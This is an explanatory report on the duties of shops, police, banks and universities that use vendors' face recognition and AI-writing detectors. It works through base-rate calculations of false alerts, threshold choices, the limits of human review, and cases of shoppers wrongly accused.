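# Testing obligations for deployers of third-party systems that generate suspicion about people

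## Alerts about people, and who supplies and acts on them

A suspicion-generating system is software that marks a particular person for scrutiny before anyone has shown that the person did something wrong. Shops use such systems to recognise people whom staff have reported for theft. Police forces use them to identify faces on CCTV, universities to find essays that a chatbot may have written, and benefit agencies and banks to pick out claims or payments that resemble past fraud. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system on people and acts on the results. It has usually bought or licensed the software from another company, the vendor. An alert is a result that the system sends to, for example, a shop worker's phone or an investigator's queue.

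*Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (2016), an American law review article, uses the term "automated suspicion algorithms" for some of these systems, those created through machine learning on government data to identify individuals likely to be engaged in crime. According to the article, they are new because they infer from known facts about a person that the person deserves suspicion, which only humans had done before. Software makes the same inference when the data belong to a supermarket or the suspected wrong is cheating on an essay, so there is little reason to limit the idea to governments and crimes.

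Facewatch, a British company that sells face recognition to shops, sent its clients nearly 300,000 alerts in the first half of 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches*. Tesco plans to use face recognition on recorded footage, rather than live checks at the door, across 3,000 stores, according to *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026) by the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

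### One alert, from the model to the shop floor

Foodstuffs North Island, the franchisor of more than 300 supermarkets in New Zealand, has published enough about its face recognition system for a reader to follow an alert from start to finish. Its *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) is the deployer's own description of how the system should run, so it is good evidence of who holds which controls but weaker evidence of what staff do in practice.

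Vix Vizion, an Australian company, supplies the face recognition model under the name Imagus. The model turns a picture of a face into a biometric template, a numerical description of the features, and scores how alike two templates are. The supermarkets chose the vendor, but others chose the training data. In *FRT Inquiry* (2025), New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner noted that the technology came from overseas and lacked training data for the New Zealand population. The Office therefore could not be completely confident that its problems with bias had been addressed, including any effect on Māori and Pacific people. The shops can read test results from NIST, a US government agency that measures face recognition algorithms, but they cannot look inside the system because nobody can open or extract the templates.

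The shop controls the watchlist, the stored set of people the system searches for. After an assault, a theft of high-value goods or a similar incident, two authorised employees check that the person meets the criteria and that the image from the shop's own CCTV is good enough, then add it to the list. They may not add anyone under 18 or anyone with a disability. An offender stays on the list for up to two years and an accomplice for three months. Each shop keeps its own list and does not share it with other shops. Vix Vizion may view the entries only for support and maintenance, and may not train its models on them.

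The shop also supplies the cameras, either dedicated ones or its existing CCTV. The system turns the face of everyone who enters into a template and compares it with the whole list. If the similarity score reaches the threshold, the system raises an alert; otherwise, it deletes the image and the template within 60 seconds. The deployer can change the threshold, and Foodstuffs has done so. It was once 90%, the Privacy Commissioner recommended 92.5%, and the shops now use 93%.

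Foodstuffs calls this number an "accuracy level", a term that is easy to misread. The number measures how similar two templates are on the vendor's scale, not how often a shop's alerts are right. During a 2024 trial in 25 supermarkets, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner counted 1,742 alerts and 1,208 confirmed matches, or about 69%. No one could have worked out that rate from the setting. To learn how many errors to expect at a score of 93, someone has to test the model on people whose identity is known, which shops do not ordinarily do.

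When an alert arrives, two trained employees must compare the images. If both find them "reasonably identical", staff respond, sometimes with a contracted security guard; otherwise, they do nothing. Staff use the entry's description of what the person did last time to decide whether to approach or just keep watch. The system deletes the new image at midnight. Head office receives an email about the alert, without the image or the template, and keeps it for three years. It can therefore count alerts and outcomes over that period, but it cannot use the emails to re-examine the face that triggered an alert. Customers see a sign at the entrance, and an employee may approach them after an alert.

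Facewatch divides the work differently. According to its privacy notice, *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy*, the vendor holds the watchlist. Shops upload suspects with a witness statement, and Facewatch reviews each report before accepting it. Facewatch also sets the threshold for alerts, sending one only at 99% similarity or when one of its analysts considers the faces a match. Elsewhere in the notice, Facewatch makes the stronger promise that a trained employee checks every alert. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a shared national watchlist as a key element of the service, so one business receives alerts about people another business reported.

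The alert gives the employee at the door pictures of the listed person, a percentage, the type of offence and any warning marker, such as one for violence. It does not include the incident report, because a shop can open only the reports it filed itself. The employee can therefore judge whether the two faces look alike, but not whether the listed person stole anything. Facewatch presents the division of labour as a selling point, telling shops that they need not worry about the sharing decision or about processing the facial data.

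A vendor may itself rely on other vendors. Facewatch runs Amazon's face recognition as a second check beside its own software, and an earlier report, Biometric Update's *Missing the mark on messaging about retail facial recognition use sparks backlash*, described it as licensing its recognition from Amazon and RealNetworks. A shop that uses such a vendor is two companies away from the people who trained the model. Facewatch was also extending the chain to the police in November 2026 by rolling out software that sends them photographs directly, according to Big Brother Watch's *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police* (2026).

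### The same chain outside shops

The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* (2025) describes how British police run face searches. An officer submits a still image, and an algorithm that the Home Office bought from Cognitec compares it with about 19 million custody photographs. A trained operator and then an investigator review the results. A benefit agency runs a scoring model on its claims, and investigators open the files of claimants who score above a limit. Turnitin's *AI Writing Detection* describes a tool that marks passages a chatbot may have written, after which a teacher decides whether to pursue the student. Omnilert's weapon detection software scans footage from a school's existing cameras for gun-shaped objects, and safety staff cancel the alert or pass it to the police, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October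 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). A bank's monitoring software scores payments against rules and past patterns, and an analyst either closes the alert or takes the customer's case further.

The links stay the same, but who controls the threshold varies. British police set it themselves. Tests had found that the Cognitec algorithm suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under, so police chiefs raised the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the difference. The share of searches that returned any potential match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about lost leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month, Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The vendor's model did not change during this time, so it was the deployer who decided how many innocent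 people's photographs investigators would see.

The university has much less say over AI-writing detectors. The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* tells students that text must reach a 98% confidence threshold before the tool flags it. The university is passing on the vendor's figure to the people it might accuse. The university's *Accessing and interpreting the AI Writing Report* explains that since July 2024 the tool has shown an asterisk in place of any score below 20%, a change meant to avoid false positives.

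### What counts as suspicion

When a bank's software refuses a loan, the refusal is the outcome, but an alert about a possible fraudster settles nothing until somebody acts on it. The ICO's *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance* draws a similar line. It sets stricter conditions for software that decides alone than for software that supports a human decision, and it adds that the human's part must be active and have a meaningful influence on the outcome. If employees order everyone the system flags to leave, the alert has in practice become the decision.

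An alert also differs from evidence. A fingerprint shown in court is used to prove a particular fact, and the defence can call its own expert to dispute it. The Home Office treats results from its face search as intelligence and "not evidential", and requires investigators to look for corroboration before they act. Turnitin likewise warns that its output should not be the sole basis for action against a student. Both positions are sensible, but they leave the deployer to find the corroborating evidence. A phone record or a witness may support a face match from CCTV, while a suspected essay may offer nothing to check beyond the essay itself.

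A self-checkout that freezes until an employee checks the shopper's bag is harder to classify, because the prompt counts as suspicion only if it rests on an inference about that shopper. If the till picks shoppers at random, the prompt falls outside the definition, though the shopper may well feel accused. The prompt falls inside if it appears because the weight in the bagging area does not match the scanned goods, or because a camera model classed a hand movement as a skipped scan. Friendly wording on the screen makes no difference. Random checks also fall inside if they are more frequent for shoppers whose loyalty cards have a history of mismatches, because that history changes their odds of being stopped.

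A weapon detection alert is about a person if it can send armed officers to that person. In October 2025 police officers drew their guns on a Baltimore County student who had been holding a bag of chips, after a principal passed on an Omnilert alert that safety staff had already cancelled, The Baltimore Banner reported. The school district might dispute that weapon detection qualifies, since it describes its alerts as "based on objects, not individuals", but a gun in an image is usually in someone's hand.

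A police watchlist alert does not always mean that the person is a suspect. The College of Policing's *Watchlist*, guidance for forces in England and Wales, allows them to list missing people at risk of harm and, in exceptional cases, victims and possible witnesses. The camera, model and threshold are the same for a missing teenager as for a wanted man, and only the reason for listing them differs. The guidance suggests partitioning the list so that officers know which kind of person they are about to stop.

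### Names for the errors

A true positive is an alert that correctly links a face to a person on the watchlist. A false positive, or false match, is an alert that mistakes one person for another. A false negative, or missed alert, occurs when a person on the watchlist passes the camera and the system gives no alert. College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) defines two rates. If ten people on the watchlist pass the camera and the system correctly flags nine, the true positive identification rate is 90%. If 1,000 people pass and the system flags one who is not on the list, the false positive identification rate is 0.1%. The College divides by everyone who passes, although strictly the false positive rate should count only searches on people who are not on the list. The two figures hardly differ when the list is short and the crowd is large.

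Raising the threshold means that fewer strangers set off alerts but more listed people get through. No setting reduces both errors, so choosing one means deciding how many missed thieves are acceptable to avoid wrongly stopping one customer. An error rate per scan will also look far smaller than an error rate per visitor, because the same shopper may be scanned repeatedly. The New Zealand trial made almost 226 million scans, including such repeats.

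These terms describe only whether the match is correct. A true positive means that the face belongs to somebody on the list, even if a shop listed that person by mistake. Neither rate gives the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct, because that also depends on how many listed people enter the shop.

### Who answers and who knows

A person flagged by an alert deals with the deployer. A shop employee asks for their bag or a university panel sends them a letter, and they complain to the shop or university. But the vendor holds much of the information needed to answer the complaint, including which faces or essays the model learned from, how it performed in tests and on whom, how its scores translate into errors, and what changed in the last update. The vendor may also disclaim responsibility by contract. One of the vendors that sold face recognition to the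 American drugstore chain Rite Aid did so for all false identifications, according to the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* describes "a dizzying lack of clarity about who is to blame" in Britain, where shops have ordered out customers who had stolen nothing.

The vendor also lacks information that the deployer has. It does not see the dim light over the entrance, the blurred photograph on the watchlist or the conversation at the door in which a customer produces a driving licence with a different name. Facewatch gets some feedback when a shop worker presses "no match", because it keeps alerts for a week for analysts to review. Vix Vizion can access the New Zealand shops' data only for support and maintenance, so its engineers may never learn which alerts were wrong. The vendor knows the model, which the deployer cannot inspect, but it needs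 the outcomes from the deployer to know how often the model was wrong in that shop.

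## How low base rates make many alerts false

To work out what share of its alerts are correct, a deployer needs the true positive identification rate (TPIR), the false positive identification rate (FPIR) and the base rate. For a face recognition camera, the base rate is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist. A laboratory can measure TPIR and FPIR, but the base rate depends on the street or shop where the camera is used.

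### Ten thousand people pass a camera

Essex Police uses Corsight's live face recognition software to look for wanted and missing people. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 89% and a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1 in 5,700 for a watchlist of 18,000 images.

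Suppose that 10,000 people pass the camera in a day and two of them are on the list. On average the system flags 1.8 of those two. One in 5,700 of the other 9,998 people sets off a false alert, which makes an average of 1.75 a day.

Over 100 such days, a million people pass, of whom 200 are on the list. The system correctly flags 178 of them and wrongly flags about 175 of the other 999,800. Staff therefore receive about 353 alerts, and about half of them identify the wrong person.

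The software produced false alerts without malfunctioning. It correctly raised no alert for more than 99.98% of the people who were not on the list, but those people outnumbered the people on the list by 5,000 to 1.

The share of false alerts rises if the system misses more people. In a University of Cambridge field test of the same software at the same threshold, the TPIR was only 50.7%, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. At that rate, the 100 days produce 101 true alerts and still about 175 false ones, so 63% of the alerts are wrong.

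### The formula

Bayes' theorem, an eighteenth-century rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer for any crowd. Call the base rate b. The fraction of passers-by who are on the list and set off an alert is b × TPIR. The fraction who are not on the list and set off an alert is (1 − b) × FPIR. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the true alerts divided by all the alerts:

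PPV = (b × TPIR) ÷ (b × TPIR + (1 − b) × FPIR)

With b at 0.0002, this gives 0.000178 ÷ (0.000178 + 0.000175), or just over 50%.

The theorem is easier to use with odds. An alert multiplies the odds that a person is on the list by TPIR ÷ FPIR, which here is about 5,070. That is strong evidence, but the odds before the alert were only 1 to 4,999, so the odds after it are about even. As a rule of thumb, most alerts are false wherever the base rate is lower than FPIR ÷ TPIR.

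The base-rate fallacy is ignoring the starting odds. A shop manager commits it by reading an FPIR of 1 in 5,700 as the chance that a customer who sets off an alert is innocent. The FPIR is the share of unlisted people who set off alerts, but the manager needs the share of people setting off alerts who are unlisted, which is one in two in this crowd.

Doctors have long known this problem from mass screening, where a good test for a rare disease can flag more healthy people than sick ones. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied the argument to software that watches computer systems for break-ins. Axelsson argued, contrary to earlier thinking, that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system. In the later journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson warned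 that the false alarm rate required may in some cases be unattainably low.

The camera example shows this. If the software caught every listed person, the share of false alerts would fall only from 50% to 47%, because there are just two people to catch. Halving the FPIR would cut that share from 50% to 33%.

Limiting the FPIR does not by itself keep the share of false alerts low either. The National Physical Laboratory reports that College of Policing guidance suggests an FPIR below 1 in 1,000 for most operations. In the example crowd, a system at that limit would produce ten false alerts and 1.8 true ones a day, so about 85% of its alerts would be false.

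### A shorter watchlist

Each face added to a watchlist gives the system another chance to mistake a stranger for someone on it. As long as the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is small, it grows in proportion to the length of the list. The National Physical Laboratory therefore expects 1 false alert in 57,000 faces with a watchlist of 1,800 images, compared with 1 in 5,700 for a list ten times as long. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) stays about the same.

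Cutting the list tenfold therefore cuts false alerts tenfold, from 1.75 a day to 0.175, or about one every six days. But if the deployer removes names at random, the number of listed visitors also falls tenfold, from 2 a day to 0.2, and true alerts drop to 0.178 a day. About half of all alerts are still wrong, because true and false alerts both fall in proportion to the length of the list.

The share of alerts that are false still depends on the chance that a listed person turns up. If the deployer keeps 1,800 local people on the list, removes those who live far away, and one listed person still passes each day, only 16% of alerts are false.

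| Watchlist and TPIR | Listed people per 10,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 images, 89% | 2 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 50% |
| 18,000 images, 50.7% | 2 | 1.01 | 1.75 | 63% |
| 1,800 images at random, 89% | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 50% |
| 1,800 local people, 89% | 1 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 16% |

This affects a shop's choice between its own list and a shared national one. Listing an offender who lives 200 miles away adds as many false alerts as listing a local one, but almost no true alerts.

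A deployer needs to know both what share of alerts are false and how many false alerts there are. Employees need the share to judge how far to trust an alert, and how often alerts arrive should not change that judgment. Managers need the number to know how many innocent customers staff will confront in a year, which is about 640 with the long list and about 64 with the short random list. A manager who knew only the share would think shortening the list had made no difference, while a manager with only the number might wrongly tell staff that the alerts had become more reliable.

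False alert rates measured on different lists are easily confused. Essex Police tells the public that the likelihood of a false alert is below 0.2%, "equating to fewer than one false alert per 57,000 faces scanned". But 0.2% is one in 500. The laboratory's figure of 0.17% is for a test list of 180,000 images, and its figure of 1 in 57,000 is for a list of 1,800.

### A cohort of essays

The same calculation applies to a university that runs essays through an AI-writing detector. The base rate is the share of students who had a chatbot write their work. The detector's detection rate replaces the TPIR, and its false positive rate replaces the FPIR.

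It is usually impossible to prove who wrote an essay, but essays from before ChatGPT are a good test of false positives. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran the commercial detector GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme, each with five essays. On the strictest setting, which counts only high-confidence "AI written" verdicts, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of pre-ChatGPT applicants. On the loosest, which also counts "mixed" verdicts and any level of confidence, that share was between 4.7% and 6.8%, depending on the year.

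Epoch AI, a research group, found that GPTZero had a 99% detection rate, catching 295 of 297 passages that chatbots had written from a short prompt. The table applies this rate and the false positive rates to 1,000 students who each hand in five essays, using a false positive rate of 6% for the loose setting.

| Students who used AI | Setting | AI users flagged | Honest students flagged | Share of flags that are false |
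|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Strict | 10 | 8 | 44% |
| 1% | Loose | 10 | 59 | 86% |
| 56% | Strict | 554 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 56% | Loose | 554 | 26 | 5% |

Isley and colleagues found that 56% of applicants submitted at least one AI-written essay in 2025, although the programme prohibited it. In a cohort like that, nearly every flag on the strict setting is correct, so AI detectors can be useful where AI use is common. In a class that drafts its essays under supervision, the share may be closer to 1%, and almost half of the same detector's flags at that setting would be wrong.

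The four honest students flagged in the 56% cohort are in a particularly bad position, because a panel that knows 99% of flags are right has little reason to believe them.

A university can get some idea of which row applies to it by counting flags. On the strict setting, the detector would flag about eight of 1,000 students even if none had cheated, so eight flags are no evidence that anyone did. If it flags 500, most of the flagged students cheated.

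A detector's score does not by itself show how likely an alert is to be true. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines an instructor whose detector returns "98% AI-generated" and asks whether that is the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the fraction of the text that looks like AI. Even if it is the probability that AI wrote the essay, the number could be right only if the vendor had assumed the correct base rate for that class.

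The 0.8% figure also comes from one detector and one kind of writing. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested seven detection methods on non-native academic writing from 2018 to 2022 and found false positive rates from 0.2% to 100%. In Epoch AI's test, GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, while another commercial product, Originality.ai, flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. A university that relies on a different detector's false positive rate could easily misjudge its own by a factor of ten.

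The number of false alerts also depends on what the university forbids. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran GPTZero on 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and it flagged none. After a chatbot rewrote the same abstracts to improve the prose, GPTZero flagged 38% of them. If a university allows that kind of help and 200 of the 1,000 students use it, about 75 students who followed the rules could be flagged, compared with eight in the strict calculation. Results may differ for student essays, and correcting grammar changes a text less than the rewriting in this experiment did.

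### Cameras where offenders are likely to be

Police forces can argue that two listed people in 10,000 is too low, because they choose where to put the camera and whom to put on the list. For less serious offences, Essex Police usually limits the list to the town where the camera will stand. Its published figures for 16 deployments total 145 alerts from about 281,000 faces, with watchlists of roughly 1,900 to 2,600 images. If the TPIR was 89%, about six in every 10,000 passers-by were on the list, which is three times the base rate in the example, even though the list was about an eighth as long.

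The force recorded no false alerts in those deployments. At the laboratory's rate, there would have been about six, or 4% of the total. The true rate may well be lower, because Essex had asked the vendor to improve the software and the laboratory's rate is based on only seven false alerts. But the force counted only 118 "positive interventions", so operators may have judged up to 27 alerts correct just by comparing two images. For one deployment, the page lists an incorrect intervention but zero incorrect alerts, and doesn't explain how both can be true.

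London's figures also support the police. The Metropolitan Police had 10 false alerts from more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* and the force's annual report. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from deployments in the same period. If each arrest followed a correct alert, only about 1% of alerts were false. The force had reduced its false alert rate to about 1 in 300,000 faces, far below the share of people in its crowds who were on its watchlist.

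Other deployments had much worse results. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reported that only 8 of 42 matches were correct in six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials. A British Transport Police pilot at busy London stations scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). One alert is too few to estimate a rate, but it shows that a system with a very low FPIR can still produce only false alerts when hardly anyone on the list walks past.

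Whether most alerts are false depends on where the system is used, so a deployer has to use local numbers to compare the share of scanned people who are on the watchlist with the rate of false alerts. For nine alerts in ten to be correct at the laboratory's rates, about 18 of every 10,000 passers-by would have to be on the list of 18,000. A police force might find that proportion outside a football ground, but a supermarket that scans every customer all week cannot select a crowd in which listed people are that common.

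### A second look

An employee who compares the two faces before anyone acts provides a second test, which in principle is very effective. If the employee approves 95% of correct alerts and 5% of false ones, the odds that an approved alert is correct are 19 times the odds before the check. This raises the share of correct alerts from 50% to 95%.

That calculation assumes that the employee's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. But the software passes on only strangers who look like someone on the list, and the employee then judges the same two pictures. An employee who can tell random strangers apart 95% of the time may do far worse with lookalikes. If the employee approves half of the false alerts, the review less than doubles the odds that an alert is correct, and about a third of the approved alerts are wrong.

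AI-writing detectors can make the same mistakes, so requiring several to agree can prevent fewer false accusations than expected. Schnell recounts an experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The average false positive rate was 61.3%. If the errors had been independent, all seven detectors should have wrongly flagged at most three of the same essays. All seven flagged 18. A university that required all seven to agree would have accused six times as many honest writers as it would expect from independent errors. These were older detectors, and Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero made more errors on international applicants, but tests can share errors whatever their error rate.

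People are also a fairly weak second test of essays. Isley and colleagues gave five admissions officers a set of 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. Of the essays that officers thought were more likely AI than human, GPTZero had classified 68% as AI-written. An officer's suspicion therefore about doubles the odds that an essay is AI-written. In the cohort where 1% of students used AI, 56% of flags were correct, and this share would rise to about 72% among flagged essays that an officer also suspected. The increase would be smaller if the officer and the detector tend to flag the same style.

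Reviewers can check an alert more reliably with evidence that does not depend on what triggered it, such as a customer's driving licence after a face recognition match or earlier drafts of a flagged essay.

### What a missed offender costs

The share of false alerts cannot be the only consideration, because a deployer could eliminate false alerts by switching the system off. According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, Paul Taylor, told the force that the test results did not support a threshold above 55, because it might then fail to identify dangerous offenders. He said the force could go down to 51, but the gain in identifications was "not necessarily worth" the extra false alarms.

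The laboratory's results allow a rough estimate of how many false alerts accompany each additional listed person found. Over the 100 days in the example, raising the threshold from 55 to 60 would prevent about 125 false alerts but miss about five more listed people, or 25 fewer false alerts for each person missed. Lowering it to 51 would find three or four more listed people but cause 230 more false alerts, nearly 70 for each person found. In that crowd, Taylor's advice would therefore mean that finding one more listed person justifies 25 false alerts but perhaps not 70.

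In Essex's own deployments, which had shorter lists and more listed people in the crowd, raising the threshold to 60 would prevent only about one false alert for each person missed, so the advice looks much more reasonable there. That does not justify a shop copying the police threshold, because the shop has a different crowd and is looking for shoplifters.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) suggests that an institution should decide how many false positives it will tolerate, for example 0.5%, before choosing a detector. This forces the institution to state its priorities before a vendor shows it an accuracy figure. But if only 1% of the cohort used AI, wrongly flagging 0.5% of honest students makes about a third of all flags false, even if the detector catches every AI user. The institution should therefore consider the base rate when setting its cap.

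The right response to an alert also depends on the consequences of acting on it. If an alert is as likely to be wrong as right, stopping everyone the system flags makes sense only if a correct stop does at least as much good as a wrong one does harm. That may be true in a search for a missing child, where an officer can approach with a friendly question. The same policy is much harder to defend when a guard orders a customer out of a shop over a stolen bottle of wine.

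*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring signals, which makes the system useless. A shop might similarly wait to act until its system has flagged a customer twice. With face recognition, this would help less than it seems, because a customer who resembles a listed thief will still resemble the thief on the next visit.

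### The same people again

An FPIR of 1 in 5,700 is an average, and the risk of a false alert is far from equal across customers. If it were equal, a customer who shopped once a week would have less than a 1% chance of a false alert in a year.

In the National Physical Laboratory's test, 401 people walked past the cameras about ten times each. With a list of 180,000 images and the threshold at 55, the system produced seven false alerts, all on three people. The averages for each group show that one Asian man and one Black man each set off one alert, and one Black woman set off the other five. The system mistook her for somebody else on about half of her walks.

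A shorter list would reduce the average risk of a false alert, but it might not reduce hers. Suppose that all five alerts matched her to the same listed face. If the deployer kept a random tenth of the list, there would be a 90% chance that this face was removed and those false matches stopped. In the other 10% of cases, the system would keep flagging her on every second visit, which for a weekly shopper means about 26 false alerts a year.

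A false alert can also harm the person on the list, because it may record them as being somewhere they never went.

False alerts are more likely for some groups than others. At a threshold of 50 and with 18,000 images, the laboratory's average FPIR is 1 in 1,900, which is within the College of Policing's limit of 1 in 1,000. For Black women it is about 1 in 375. If the system scanned 10,000 Black women and two were on the list, about 94% of alerts would be wrong, compared with 74% at the average rate. White participants had no false alerts at that setting. The figure for Black women is imprecise because only ten people in the test had a false alert at that threshold. Even so, the laboratory found the differences between groups statistically significant and judged the system not equitable at that threshold. At 55, the threshold Essex uses, it found no significant difference, though seven alerts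 are too few to detect one.

Street results show a similar pattern. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that four of the six people the system misidentified in the Cambridge field test were Black, although only a quarter of the 188 actors were. The researchers thought chance alone was unlikely to explain this. The BBC reported that eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts involved Black people; the force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Both counts are small, but they come from separate tests and from two vendors' software.

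Essay detectors may spread their errors more evenly. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero's loosest setting falsely flagged 1.4% of essays from 2020. If these errors had been random, about 6.8% of applicants would have had at least one of their five essays flagged. The actual figure was 6.4%, so few applicants can have had several flagged. A student whose ordinary style resembles a chatbot's could still get flagged in one course after another. Karr and colleagues found higher scores for texts with many long and academic words.

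A deployer that counts only alerts and scans cannot tell whether staff stopped 26 customers once each or one customer 26 times. The New Zealand supermarkets' head office could not tell from its alert emails whether the same innocent person had triggered another alert, because the emails contain no image.

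## False accusations that do not come from a false match

A shop can make a false accusation, treating an innocent person as a thief, even when the software's match is correct. Apart from false matches, false accusations have two causes. One is a wrong listing, where the software recognises the customer correctly but the customer never did what they are listed for. The other is a mishandled alert, where staff confront someone other than the person flagged or treat a lead as proof.

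A false match, a wrongful watchlist entry and a mistake by staff all look the same to the customer, who hears only that the system has identified a shoplifter. Two facts usually distinguish them, namely whether the customer was on the watchlist and whether the system raised an alert for that customer's face. If the system flagged someone who was not on the list, it made a false match. If an innocent person was on the list, the listing was wrong. If the customer was not on the list and the system raised no alert for their face, staff picked the wrong person. The shop and the vendor have this information, and the customer has to ask for it.

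Many cases stay unresolved because those facts are missing. Staff at a Budgens told a woman to leave, saying she had stolen "loads of meat" the previous week, though she and her husband had not been there for months. That could be a false match or a wrong listing. According to Tech Times UK's *'I Was Scared To Go Into a Shop'* (2026), the Labour MP Allison Gardner asked at a House of Commons meeting whether one such case came from a glitch, an honest mistake by a shop worker or something else.

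The clearest example of a false match in a shop is probably one the BBC reported in May 2024. Facewatch's system flagged a 19-year-old woman within a minute of her entering a Home Bargains in Manchester to buy chocolate. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) recounts that staff searched her bag and threw her out. Facewatch later acknowledged its error to her. In the better documented cases since then, the companies have said that the software was right.

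### The wrong customer in the aisle

Warren Rajah was shopping at a Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle, south London, when two managers and a security guard surrounded him and told him that the face recognition system had flagged him. The system had flagged another shopper, according to Paul, in *Sainsbury’s apologises after kicking innocent man out of supermarket*. Staff made him leave and referred him to Facewatch. He had to send the company his passport and a photograph of himself to learn that he was not on its database.

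Sainsbury's apologised, offered him a £75 voucher and said the cause was "the wrong person being approached in store". Facewatch also blamed human error and said, in a statement quoted in GB News' *Sainsbury's shopper wrongly kicked out of store*, that its system "did not play any part" in staff approaching him. That is true only in that the system never matched his face. Staff were looking for somebody because the system had sent them an alert.

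SmarterArticles describes an employee looking back and forth between a phone and Rajah's face before nodding to her colleagues. If that is accurate, a person checked him against a picture and still got it wrong. An alert in a shop requires two comparisons. Someone compares the new camera image with the watchlist photograph, and then someone has to find that customer among the people in the shop, who have moved since the image was taken. Companies tend to describe only the first comparison, but getting it right does not make the second any easier. Tech Times UK describes another case, in which staff stopped a woman after the system had identified people walking in behind her.

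Sainsbury's said that Rajah's case was the first in which a manager had approached the wrong shopper, and that Facewatch had not falsely identified anyone, according to Retail Gazette's *Facial recognition*. It happened again on 6 August 2026 at the East Dulwich store, where managers told Matt Arnold, who was waiting at a self-service checkout, that they could not serve him because of an incident earlier in the week. Facewatch told the trade magazine Asian Trader that its technology was "not at fault", and Sainsbury's again blamed human error, according to *Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*.

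According to Retail Customer Experience's *UK supermarket pauses facial recognition system after customer wrongly accused* (2026), Sainsbury's said that employees had mishandled a valid alert and that a trained manager must review each potential match. Both statements can be true, because a manager who has reviewed the match can still approach the wrong customer. Sainsbury's suspended the system in that store while it investigated. Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026) reported that the company had the system in 55 stores in July 2026 and planned to add up to 150 more before Christmas. That expansion would require many more managers to review matches and identify the right customer on the shop floor.

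### The right face on the wrong list

Byron Long, 66, bought cat treats for £7 at a B&M in Cardiff on 9 April 2025. When he returned on 29 April, an employee told him in front of other customers that he was barred for stealing £75 worth of goods on the earlier visit. Shipton (2025) reported in *Shopper falsely accused following misuse of facial recognition technology* that the shop's own CCTV showed him paying. The software had recognised him correctly, but the watchlist entry it matched him to already contained the false accusation.

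B&M apologised, said that "sadly we don't always get it right" and offered a £25 voucher, which he refused. Facewatch replied that authorised users submit the incident data and must confirm that it is accurate. The company said it had suspended the user responsible. Neither company explained how a paying customer came to be listed. Someone may have misread the footage, attached the wrong man's picture to a real theft or invented the incident.

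Big Brother Watch complained to the ICO that Facewatch's answer contradicted its own policy of reviewing every incident. Both can be true, but the explanation doesn't reassure customers: a Facewatch reviewer can check that a report is complete and that the footage seems to show a theft, but cannot see the till records or what happened outside the clip the shop chose to send. *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused* (Shipton, 2026) reports that the ICO was seeking information from both companies in February 2026. The ICO had told Facewatch in 2023 that it might consider enforcement if anyone reported further incidents.

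Ian Clayton, a 67-year-old from Chester, was probably also wrongly listed, although news reports presented his case as a failure of face recognition. A Home Bargains store ordered him out in February 2026. When he contacted Facewatch, it sent him a photograph and an allegation that he had hidden items in a bag and stolen them. After a review, it told him that he "should not have been on our system" and deleted his details (Donaldson, 2026, *Pensioner kicked out of shop after facial recognition technology wrongly identified him*). A false match would not have required Facewatch to remove him, because he would not have been on the list. Home Bargains declined to comment, so it is not known why somebody connected him with the theft.

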